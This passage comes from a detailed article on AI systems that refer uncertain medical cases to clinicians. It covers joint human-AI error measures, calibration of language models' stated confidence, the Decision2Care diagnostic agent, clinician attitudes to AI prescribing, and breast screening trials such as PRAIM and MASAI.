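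*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar approach for CT scans of the liver. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI at early scarring, and choosing between them cut the number of radiologist assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

### Measuring the pair together

The risk-coverage curve leaves out whatever happens to referred cases, so it can make an AI that refers nearly everything look ideal. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, a paper from the 2024 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, count the errors of both parties:

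joint error at coverage c = (AI's errors on cases it keeps + doctors' errors on referred cases) ÷ all cases

In the invented example, the joint error is 15.0% with no referrals, 12.0% when the 20% of cases best suited to referral are referred, and 14.4% when the clinician reads every case. Beyond the referral rate with the lowest error, each further referral raises the error on average.

Konuk and colleagues drew such curves for ovarian tumours, using ultrasound images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. Sixty-six doctors took part, and about 14 assessed each exam. Every combination of AI and doctors outperformed both alone at some point on its curve. The best coverage was 60% with one method of estimating certainty and 95% with another. On ultrasound machines absent from the training data, the combination's F1 score was about 4% higher than that of the AI or the doctors alone, with doctors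 reading only a quarter of the cases.

These peaks are probably optimistic, because the researchers located them on the finished curves, but a hospital has to choose its threshold beforehand. They also found that more cases needed referral when the data came from unfamiliar hospitals or machines, and they warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not work there.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

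The safety argument is that if every case goes to whichever of the AI and the clinician is less likely to be wrong, the pair cannot do worse on average than either alone. But the system has to estimate which one that is, and it has the least data where an autonomous tier most depends on that estimate. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the UK referral zones on 12,169 exams, 243 of them with cancer. If 3% of those cancers, about seven, had very low scores and radiologists had found four of them, the radiologists' true detection rate on such cancers could be anywhere from 18% to 90%. Smoothing the estimate with data from neighbouring scores helps only if radiologists do about equally well at those scores.

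The way true outcomes were measured is another weakness. In the New York data, a woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy found it within 120 days. Women whose cancers the radiologist missed would seldom have had a biopsy in that time, which probably explains much of the New York radiologists' 96.7% sensitivity. The UK first readers, judged on outcomes over 39 months, had a sensitivity of 62.7%. The New York test set also contained only about 30 cancers. CoDoC's sensitivity was ten points higher than the AI's, a difference of three women.

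Short follow-up also distorts the comparison. If a cancer that only the AI suspected is not diagnosed during follow-up, it counts as a false alarm by the AI, which makes referral look more useful than it is. Cancers that neither the AI nor the clinician suspected go uncounted, as in the German study. The tuberculosis data avoid this problem because everyone had the sputum test, whatever their X-ray showed.

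The readings are also historical, as in Leibig and colleagues' simulation, and radiologists may read differently when they know that an AI referred the case to them. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work "purely theoretical". Jia and colleagues' objection to relying on confidence alone also applies, because CoDoC cannot consider a patient's history.

Most studies in this field simulate the clinician, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' actual assessments of 324 chest X-rays. Ordinary learning to defer was right 92.0% of the time, the same as the AI alone, and the radiologists were right 91.9% of the time. Adding a third option, referring the case to the radiologist along with the AI's finding, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions referred.

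A referral rule that used only the disease in question, and nothing from the image, also reached 97.5%. The gain therefore seems to come from assigning all cases of a disease to whichever reader, AI or radiologist, was better at it, and not from spotting difficult X-rays. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues had to pool them into one average reader, who does not correspond to any real radiologist.

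### Unfamiliar, tired and overloaded clinicians

A referral rule trained on one group of clinicians may not suit another. CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every UK reader whose work it had not seen, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity, but these readers worked in the same screening programme. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) notes that systems trained on a fixed group generalise poorly to new individuals, and proposes using a few sample readings from each new person to adapt the rule to them.

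A clinician's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their referral rule uses the time and whether the clinician's recent answers were right. In a simulated working week of chest X-rays, it raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. A simpler version, with a separate rule for each part of the day and no feedback on recent answers, reached 0.837.

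Mou and colleagues exaggerated the simulated decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller. The system also gets feedback on the clinician's accuracy only from cases it refers, so if it rarely refers, it cannot detect that a tired clinician has recovered. In breast screening, it may take years to discover that a reader missed a cancer.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a clinician whose fatigue grows with each referral. The system receives a reward for every correct answer and a penalty if referrals leave a set range, such as 55% to 65% of cases. It outperformed earlier methods at equal coverage, but the tests used simulated clinicians who made errors at random, regardless of case difficulty, and never recovered from fatigue during a session.

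Both designs let the AI handle more cases on its own as the clinician tires, even though the AI has not become more accurate. A hospital that has promised to miss no more than 3% of cancers could break that promise because its radiologist was tired. Giving the radiologist a break or passing the case to a colleague would be safer.

Limited staff time raises a similar problem. If the clinician in the invented example can read only 100 of the 1,000 cases, they should read those scoring 30–50%, which prevents 18 errors, rather than those scoring 10–30%, which prevents 12. Mozannar and Sontag handle a fixed limit on referrals this way, ranking cases by how much higher the network scores referral than its own best answer and referring from the top.

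A fixed budget does not account for the queue of cases waiting for review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses a referral penalty that changes with the length of that queue and includes the effect of delay. It also describes work by Alves and colleagues on individual workload limits for several experts, and by Lykouris and Weng on deciding which cases to admit to human review and in what order.

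In an emergency department, where waiting can harm patients, it makes sense for the threshold to change with the length of the queue. Screening exams can usually wait a few days, so a screening programme would do better to fix the clearing threshold and let the queue grow. Otherwise, a woman's chance of having a radiologist look at her mammogram would depend on how busy the clinic was that week.

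## Language models that state their own confidence

The referral rules above use a number that a purpose-built classifier calculates for each possible answer. A general language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes text instead. Given a scan, it can write "no sign of a tumour", but it doesn't attach a probability to that sentence. A developer who wants such a model to act alone on some cases must first get a confidence score from it.

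### Four ways to get a number

- Asking for it. The prompt tells the model to add a confidence from 0 to 100 to its answer. This works with any model, even one that a hospital can reach only through a chat window. But the number is just more generated text, and nothing forces it to match how often the model is right.
- Reading token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If each possible answer has a letter, the developer can read off the letters' probabilities and scale them to add up to 1. Free text is harder, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability of a single diagnosis between them.
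- Sampling repeated answers. The developer runs the same case several times with some randomness and counts how often the answers agree. This needs no access to the model's internals, but five runs cost five times as much as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.
- Training a probe. Inside the model, text takes the form of long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small separate network that learns to turn these numbers into a probability. It needs a model whose internals are open and a stock of cases with known diagnoses, and it may fail on cases unlike those.

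In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) consider stated confidence the most practical of these methods, but say it is poorly calibrated unless developers train the model further. They add that token probabilities become less reliable after developers tune a model on human ratings of its answers, a usual step in making a chatbot. Some companies don't release token probabilities.

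### Stated confidence on brain scans

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence can be used to decide which of its answers to accept. Eight open models assessed whether each of 3,888 single MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and gave a confidence for each answer. 1,206 slices came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and experts had marked abnormal tissue in 70% of those slices. The other 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers.

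The researchers tried every possible threshold on the patients' slices, looking for one at which no more than 5% of the accepted answers were wrong. Even with the correct answers in hand, they found none for any model. Results for four of the eight were:

| Model | Abnormal slices detected | Volunteers' slices correctly called normal | Average stated confidence | Patients' slices kept at 10% error | Patients' slices kept at 20% error |
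|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42% | 96% | 88–90% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42% | 73% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 53% | 92–94% | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 69% | 95–96% | 0% | 58% |

None of the eight models could safely clear normal scans in this group. When a model answered "no tumour" for a slice from a patient's scan, it was wrong at least 54% of the time.

The stated number depended mostly on which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B averaged 97% confidence when it answered "tumour" and 90.5% when it answered "no tumour", whether or not the answer was right. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate this effect from any real ability to detect errors:

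covariance of confidence and correctness = q(1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀) × (r₁ − r₀) + covariance within each answer

Here q is the share of "tumour" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidences for "tumour" and "no tumour", and r₁ and r₀ are the shares of those answers that are right. Healthy volunteers have no tumours, so for them r₁ is 0 and r₀ is 1, and a model that is more confident when it answers "tumour" is more confident when it is wrong. Among the patients, "tumour" was right more often than "no tumour", so the same tendency made confidence seem to track correctness. For all eight models, the correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs in the two groups.

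A hospital that tested a model on only one group could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. InternVL2.5-8B was wrong on 4% of the volunteers' slices, so it would meet the 5% target on that group without referring anyone, yet it missed more than half of the abnormal slices. The mix of patients also affects how often a "tumour" answer is wrong. About 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers were wrong when 70% of slices were abnormal, but 81% would be wrong if only 10% were abnormal.

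Stated confidence also barely reflected the greater risk of missing small lesions. Qwen3.6-27B's detection rate was nearly twice as high for the largest lesions as for the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 95% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

Some of the models' answers may have been unfairly counted as errors. Experts had marked the abnormal tissue using several types of MRI image, while the models saw one slice of one type, on which a lesion might be invisible. The researchers repeated the test for four models using only large lesions and normal slices well away from any marked tissue, and still found no threshold that met the 5% target. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger commercial models.

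### Training a model to give better numbers

Senoglu and colleagues tried to train a model to state its confidence more accurately. They made four versions of each medical image question by pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target for its stated confidence. Training also penalised the model if its confidence did not change by the same amount as its accuracy between versions. For example, if blacking out the image cut accuracy from 80% to 30%, confidence should also fall by 50 percentage points.

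MedGemma was trained on one question set, OmniMedVQA, and tested on that set and two others. AUROC measures how well the model's stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each pair of figures gives the results before and after training.

| Test set | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 71% / 81% | 0.146 / 0.184 | 0.63 / 0.93 |
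| PMC-VQA | 46% / 46% | 0.445 / 0.097 | 0.53 / 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 24% / 23% | 0.656 / 0.184 | 0.49 / 0.51 |

On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, training made the model much less overconfident, but its confidence scores still did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. No other method tested did so either. A hospital could use the lower scores to justify referring every such question, but not to choose which ones to refer. The large gain in AUROC came on the set that supplied the training questions.

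Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, changed the form of the output instead. They trained two versions of one medical model on the same images. One writes its answer as text, and the other has an extra component that gives a probability for each option in a list. With the extra component, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.08 for classifying images and from 0.30 to 0.01 for findings on chest X-rays, with no clear difference in accuracy.

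The comparison is somewhat biased toward the second version, which learned from 155,729 separate decisions, while the text version learned from 23,558 written answers covering the same images. The researchers also had to reconstruct the text version's confidence from token probabilities, which didn't always work. When counting blood cells, the text version's written answers were closer to the truth than the second version's, but the reconstructed probabilities never ranked the correct count first. The low confidence in the correct count came from the reconstruction method, and a hospital that relied on those probabilities would refer the wrong cases.

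### Declining to answer

A model could also refer a case by choosing not to answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from two medical collections. They used four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with essential details removed, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty by the number of answers in a conformal prediction set.

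Accurate models often answered when they should have abstained. Adding the option to abstain generally raised uncertainty much more than removing the details did, although GPT-4.1 and some other models were exceptions. In a clinic, removing details should have the larger effect, because missing information is a common reason to hold off on a decision. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

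Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models almost never abstain when medical questions are uncertain, as the title of their paper, *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, indicates. Tang and Chen cite both papers as evidence that a model's tendency to abstain is almost unrelated to its accuracy. If so, a more accurate model will not necessarily be better at referring the right cases. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of uncertainty estimates depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question, so a threshold that works in cardiology may not work in dermatology.

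A developer can avoid part of this problem with written rules. Software can check that the notes include the patient's age, current drugs and recent test results before the case goes to the model, and refer the case if any of these are missing.

### Combining a stated number with a probe

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a referral system that uses both a stated probability and a probe. It reads radiologists' written reports on MRI scans of the lower back and decides whether three kinds of narrowing are present at each of six levels of the spine. A hundred reports supplied 1,800 such questions, and the correct answer to about 95% of them was no. The system works as follows:

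1. The language model writes a probability that the narrowing is present, with the main reason for and the main reason against.
2. A probe averages the hidden states from the model's last layer over the whole answer and calculates a second probability.
3. The software takes the mean of the two as a combined probability.
4. It calculates confidence as 2 × |p − 0.5| and refers the least confident questions to a person, along with the model's reasons.

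Suppose the model writes 60% and the probe gives 20%. The combined probability is 40%, which means "no" with a confidence of only 0.2. The probe alone would give "no" with a confidence of 0.6.

The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on answers from a 70-billion-parameter one, after removing answers that contradicted the known labels. The last column below shows accuracy on the questions the system does not refer, averaged over every possible referral rate.

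| Source of the probability | F1 score | Calibration error (ECE) | Average accuracy on kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.88 | 0.27 | 98.8% |
| Probe | 0.93 | 0.01 | 99.7% |
| Mean of the two | 0.94 | 0.14 | 99.7% |

Always answering "no" would be right about 95% of the time, which makes the accuracies less impressive. Before tuning, the small model's stated probability had an average accuracy of 89.7%, below that baseline. The probe already averaged 99.5% before tuning, so the hidden states contained information that the stated probability did not reflect.

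When the system referred fewer than 5% of questions, using the probe to choose the referrals and the combined probability to answer the rest worked best, though the advantage was slight. A developer can test the probe and the combined probability separately.

In a small trial, 20 biomedical researchers answered the 30 questions the system was least certain about. If they disagreed with the model, they saw its reasons and could change their answer. All 20 were more accurate after seeing the reasons, and on average they then did better than the model alone. They were also better than chance at judging when to accept the model's view. But none were spine specialists, and because they saw the reasons only when they disagreed, the process could not correct mistakes that a person and the model both made.

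The task is also easier than diagnosis, because a radiologist has already examined the scan and written down the findings.

### Decision2Care and its four confident errors

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, describe Decision2Care, a system that investigates emergency patients step by step, starting with the patient's history. At each step, a model gives a probability for every available action, such as examining the patient or ordering a scan, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into an action. Once the system has settled on a diagnosis, it asks the model whether this is the main diagnosis for this admission and uses the probability of "yes" as the confidence score.

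The main version uses Jev, a model built to give probabilities instead of text. A general language model reached similar diagnostic accuracy (87.2% against 86.5%) when its token probabilities were read in the same way.

The researchers tested the system on records of 546 admissions to a Boston hospital, each for one of 12 diseases. They set the confidence threshold at 0.70 so that the system would keep about half of the cases and send the rest to a clinician. In the main run, it kept 269 cases (49.3%) and got 265 of them right (98.5%, 95% confidence interval 96.2% to 99.4%). Of its 71 errors, 67 were in cases it sent to a clinician.

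Repeated sampling was about as reliable but far more expensive. MIRA-v2, a language-model system that measures agreement among five complete investigations, cost between US$103 and US$399 for all 546 admissions. Decision2Care's single investigation cost US$1.31.

The four errors that it kept all involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas.

| Recorded diagnosis | Decision2Care's diagnosis | Diagnosis after removing one imaging report |
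|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis caused by gallstones | Inflamed gallbladder | Still wrong |
| Inflamed gallbladder | Gallstones without inflammation | Correct |
| Inflamed gallbladder | Blocked bile duct | Correct |
| Inflamed gallbladder | Bleeding into the abdomen | Correct |

In each case, confidence was between 0.23 and 0.47 until a single imaging report raised it to between 0.72 and 0.85. For the patient with pancreatitis, an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the system adopted that diagnosis without having ordered the blood test for pancreatic enzymes. When the researchers added the enzyme result from the patient's record, the diagnosis stayed the same but confidence fell to 0.62, low enough for referral.

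The error about bleeding is more debatable. The CT scan was taken the day after surgeons removed the patient's gallbladder, and it did show blood. The system named this complication, while the hospital had recorded the disease that led to the operation.

A stricter threshold would have caught these errors only by referring many more cases. A written rule, such as requiring an enzyme result before accepting a gallbladder diagnosis, would have caught the pancreatitis case with fewer referrals. It would work like COBIx's comparison with the endoscopy.

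The overall figure of 98.5% also depends heavily on appendicitis. The system kept 130 of the 148 appendicitis cases and got them all right. Of the other 398 admissions it kept only 139, or 35%, and four of those (2.9%) were wrong. Many patients in a real emergency department have none of the 12 diseases, and the threshold might perform quite differently there.

Bao and colleagues tested the confidence score by replacing the decisive test results with normal ones. Overall accuracy fell to 22%, and the system kept only 4% of cases. It therefore referred most of the cases it misdiagnosed, but about one in six of the diagnoses it kept was wrong. They did not assess calibration, and they simulated the referrals from old records, with no clinician taking over the cases.

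### Asking for another test

When Decision2Care is uncertain, it can investigate further before deciding whether to refer, which the schemes for reading mammograms cannot do. It would have given the right diagnosis in 59.3% of cases from the history alone, compared with 86.5% after the investigation. For one patient with a blood clot in the lung, the probability of that diagnosis was 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and 0.96 after one of the chest.

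Requesting a test is an action tier between acting alone and handing the case over. Suppose software may send a patient home only if the risk of a disease is below 1%, and a patient has a risk of 5%. A blood test is normal in 95% of people without the disease and 10% of those with it. After a normal result, the patient's risk is about 0.6% and the software can act. After an abnormal result, it is about 49% and the case goes to a doctor. The test would spare about 91% of such patients a referral. A test that could not move the risk across the 1% threshold would be a waste.

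MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI* describes a 2026 framework that builds this step into diagnostic systems. Its Epistemic Virtue Score checks whether a system's confidence fits the evidence and the complexity of the case. If confidence is too high, the system pauses and points out the mismatch. It can then request a particular test or more of the patient's history, or recommend a specialist. The researchers are adding the framework to systems based on records from the same Boston hospital, and the article gives no results.

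The check can help only if it uses something other than the model's own confidence. In the pancreatitis case, the warning sign was a missing test. If the same model had given a second score based on the same ultrasound report, that score might well have agreed with the first.

### Systems that prescribe

Confidence matters more when a system's output is an action that reaches the patient directly, such as a prescription. Utah is running a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. *The Clinician's Veto* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs but does not explain whether the system uses a confidence score, fixed rules or both to decide when to pass a request to a clinician. The list of drugs is itself a fixed rule, since it limits what the system may renew regardless of its confidence.

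Fixed rules suit renewals well because many of the dangers are facts the model may not have, like the transplant history in the COBIx example. A patient's kidneys may have got worse since the last prescription, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the first. A rule that requires a recent kidney test and an up-to-date drug list would stop the renewal if either were missing.

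*The Clinician's Veto* also surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. Few supported AI prescribing without a clinician's approval. Support was highest (23.5%) for renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, and was no more than about 5% for any new prescription. Two thirds (67.4%) would not permit any AI prescribing unless the system automatically passed low-confidence cases to a clinician.

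Respondents also cared whether the score was calibrated. They rated a mechanism with a calibrated score 3.7 on average and one with an uncalibrated score 2.1, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better than having no such mechanism. By that standard, just asking a language model how sure it is would be worse than having no mechanism. Only 5.3% thought AI companies should have the main responsibility for setting the threshold.

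The survey also asked what a clinician should see when a case arrives. If several treatments were reasonable, 71% of respondents wanted a list of the options. If the system had data on too few similar patients, 47% wanted no recommendation and 37% still wanted the list. A system that changed its display to match these preferences would have to distinguish ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones, which current methods do poorly.

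The respondents placed more responsibility for any patient harm on organisations than on individuals. The gap was smallest when the system had reported low confidence and a clinician had approved the prescription anyway. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and their answers show what clinicians would accept but don't establish that it is safe.

The paper concludes that a system with proper safeguards would be closer to supervised decision support than to an autonomous agent. Whether that is true depends on how many cases the system refers to a clinician. With its threshold at 0.70, Decision2Care would still have made 269 of 546 diagnoses without a clinician, and the threshold would have been the only supervision for those patients.

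## Breast screening trials of AI that clears normal exams

Decision2Care was tested only on old records, but breast screening programmes have tried graded autonomy in working clinics, with far more patients. Most of the evidence on clearing normal mammograms comes from four studies: the simulation by Leibig and colleagues and three prospective studies, PRAIM in Germany, MASAI in Sweden and AITIC in Spain. No woman's result in any of the four depended on the AI alone. The table lists the simulation first, then the other three by how much authority they gave the AI.

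| Study | Size | What the AI did with low-scoring exams | Radiologists who read those exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues, 2022 | 82,851 past exams | Cleared them in a simulation | Two, at the time of screening |
| PRAIM, 2025 | 461,818 women | Tagged them as normal | Two |
| MASAI, 2026 | 105,934 women | Assigned them to a single reader | One |
| AITIC, 2026 | 31,301 women | Cleared them in one of two parallel strategies | Two, in the other strategy |

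### How a less accurate AI can improve the result

Leibig and colleagues' AI performed worse than the average radiologist, but combining the two improved both sensitivity and specificity. The combination did better because radiologists decided the exams the AI was unsure about, whereas the AI alone had to give an answer on every exam. The AI's AUROC was 0.951 on all exams from the two outside sites and 0.982 on the ones it was confident about.

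The next table shows a possible breakdown of results for 1,000 women with cancer and 10,000 healthy women. The split into bands is invented, but the totals match the published results. Each pair of figures gives cancers found and false alarms.

| AI's score | Cancers in the band | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 15 / 200 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Middle | 272 | 200 / 370 | 148 / 670 | 200 / 370 |
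| High | 698 | 657 / 90 | 698 / 200 | 698 / 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 872 / 660 | 846 / 870 | 898 / 570 |

The AI does badly in the middle band, and the combination does not use its answers there. In the high band, the safety net finds 41 cancers that the radiologist missed but adds 110 false alarms. Clearing the low band avoids 200 false alarms but misses 15 cancers that would otherwise have been found.

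Clearing exams can only cause cancers to be missed, so the gain in sensitivity must come from the safety net. The results for different pairs of thresholds follow this pattern. The first two columns show how the researchers set the thresholds on their tuning data, and the others show the results at the outside sites.

| Cancers below the lower threshold | Healthy women above the upper threshold | Change in sensitivity (points) | Change in specificity (points) | Exams correctly cleared |
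|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | −0.4 | +2.5 | 73.8% |
| 3% | 1% | +1.2 | +1.7 | 63.0% |
| 3% | 2% | +2.6 | +1.0 | 63.0% |
| 3% | 5% | +4.9 | −1.3 | 63.0% |
| 1% | 2% | +3.8 | −0.1 | 44.5% |

Leibig and colleagues used the setting in the third row for their main results. In the first row, where the AI clears more exams as normal and the safety net is stricter, the gain in sensitivity disappears.

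These comparisons are with one radiologist, whereas German screening uses two. The test data contained only cancers that the two readers had found between them, so double reading would score 100% by definition. The combination scored 89.8%, which is better than a single reader but well below double reading. Both readers could use the software, but they would then both miss any cancer it cleared.

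Leaving out interval cancers also overstates radiologists' sensitivity. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 Danish mammograms, counted cancers diagnosed within two years of the exam. Sensitivity was 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for double reading, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist in Leibig and colleagues' study.

The omission also affects the AI's miss rate. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI gave each exam a score from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1 to 7 included 26 of the 949 cancers found at screening (2.7%) but 109 of the 305 interval cancers (36%). Clearing those exams would have missed 10.8% of all the cancers. Radiologists had already missed the 109, so leaving the exams unread would not have made the outcome worse for those women. But a normal report from such a system would be less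 reassuring than readers would expect from the 2.7% figure alone.

Possible gains are hidden too. The Norwegian AI gave its top score to 122 of the interval cancers (40%), and a safety net might have led radiologists to find some of them earlier.

A newer version of an AI can also be better at flagging cancers found at screening but no better at flagging interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial product. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. A developer who tested only on cancers that radiologists had found would have missed the lack of improvement on interval cancers.

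### PRAIM and the safety net in practice

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, ran from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each exam, and each could choose between Vara's viewer and their usual software without AI. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one radiologist used Vara's viewer. This group included 260,739 women, and for 59% of them only one radiologist used the viewer. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

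After a statistical correction, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct. Detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, and detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, though the increase in invasive cancer could be chance. Some DCIS would become invasive if left alone, but some would never cause harm, and treating those cases only hurts the patient. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two or three years of follow-up to judge the balance of benefit and harm.

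The safety net helped radiologists find many of the additional cancers. In the AI group, the software scored 3,959 exams as highly suspicious. Radiologists had already flagged 1,726 of these, so the alert appeared only on the other 2,233. They changed their minds about 1,077 of those (48%). Of these women, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer, which was invasive in 142. About 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

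Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the second radiologist could have flagged some of them. The 1,156 rejected alerts are still unresolved. Some rejections correctly spared healthy women a recall, and others may turn out to be missed cancers. Leibig and colleagues had assumed that radiologists would accept every alert, which was far from what happened.

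### The bias from letting radiologists choose

Letting radiologists choose their software nearly spoiled the comparison. The "normal" tag appeared in Vara's worklist before anyone opened the exam. Some radiologists read all the tagged exams in Vara, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because meetings about suspicious exams ran more smoothly if everyone had marked the images in the same program.

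As a result, the control group contained a larger share of suspicious exams. Only 53.3% of its exams had the "normal" tag, compared with 59.4% in the AI group. The control group therefore had more cancers to find, which made its detection rate too high for a fair comparison.

Eisemann and colleagues dropped their planned analysis and used overlap weighting instead. They estimated each exam's probability e of being in the AI group from its tag and the radiologists who read it, then gave exams in the AI group a weight of 1 − e and exams in the control group a weight of e. If a pair of radiologists used Vara's viewer for 80% of their tagged exams, each of those exams gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the others gets 0.8, so the pair contributes equally to both groups. A pair that always used the same software has almost no influence.

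| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the difference in detection and reversed the difference in recalls. Radiologists' preference for reading tagged exams in Vara's viewer cannot explain the reversal, because it would have lowered the AI group's recall rate. More likely, the radiologists who used the viewer most also recalled the most women.

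The study's conclusions therefore depend heavily on the weighting. Several alternative methods gave similar results. The researchers also applied the weighting to a sham intervention that could have no effect and estimated a difference of 0.8%, close to the true value of zero. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several per cent could remain.

### If nobody had read the tagged exams

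In PRAIM, radiologists read and recalled 3,067 of the 262,055 women whose exams the AI had tagged as normal. They found the 45 cancers mentioned earlier, or one for every 68 recalls, compared with one for every seven recalls across the whole study.

Each exam was read twice, so there were about 11,600 readings for each of the 45 cancers. At the mean of 39 seconds per reading given earlier, that is 126 hours of work. A programme that leaves such exams unread implicitly decides that finding one more cancer is not worth 126 hours of reading and 67 false alarms.

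The software's miss rate may be higher than these 45 cancers suggest. Radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged exams in the control group (1 in 4,300) and 20 among 154,891 in the AI group (1 in 7,700). The difference could be due to chance, or to automation bias if radiologists who saw the tag looked less carefully. If it was automation bias, the control group gives the better estimate of the miss rate, 2.1% instead of 1.6%.

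Reading times are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. In Vara's viewer, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged exam, 30 seconds on an exam with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on one with a safety-net alert. Normal exams are quicker to read anyway, and Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group, so they could not tell how much time the tags saved.

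They recalculated the results as if every tagged exam had gone straight to a normal report. Reading work fell by 56.7%, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group (4.9% to 29.9%), and recalls were 15.0% lower. The gain in detection barely changed because nearly all of it came from untagged exams. Like Leibig and colleagues' simulation, the calculation assumes radiologists would read the remaining exams just as well, and it covers only cancers found at screening.

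Alexander Katalinic, one of the study's leaders, was more cautious when he spoke to Inside Precision Medicine. He suggested that AI could replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for exams tagged as normal.

### MASAI and the change from two readers to one

MASAI tested a similar arrangement in a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Because radiologists could not choose which exams went into which group, the trial avoided the selection bias that PRAIM had to correct for.

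The software was Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, which scores exams from 1 to 10. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe the workflow:

- Scores of 1 to 7: one radiologist read the exam without the AI's marks.
- Scores of 8 and 9: one radiologist read it with the AI's marks on the image.
- A score of 10: two radiologists read it with the marks.

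Radiologists also recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

If a tenth of exams score 10, this scheme needs 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports an actual reduction of 44.2%. A programme that keeps one reader for every exam can cut readings by at most half.

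Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, the rates were 5.1 and 6.1, a difference just short of statistical significance. The trial's main question was whether interval cancers would become more common. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published those results in January 2026, after two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

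| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

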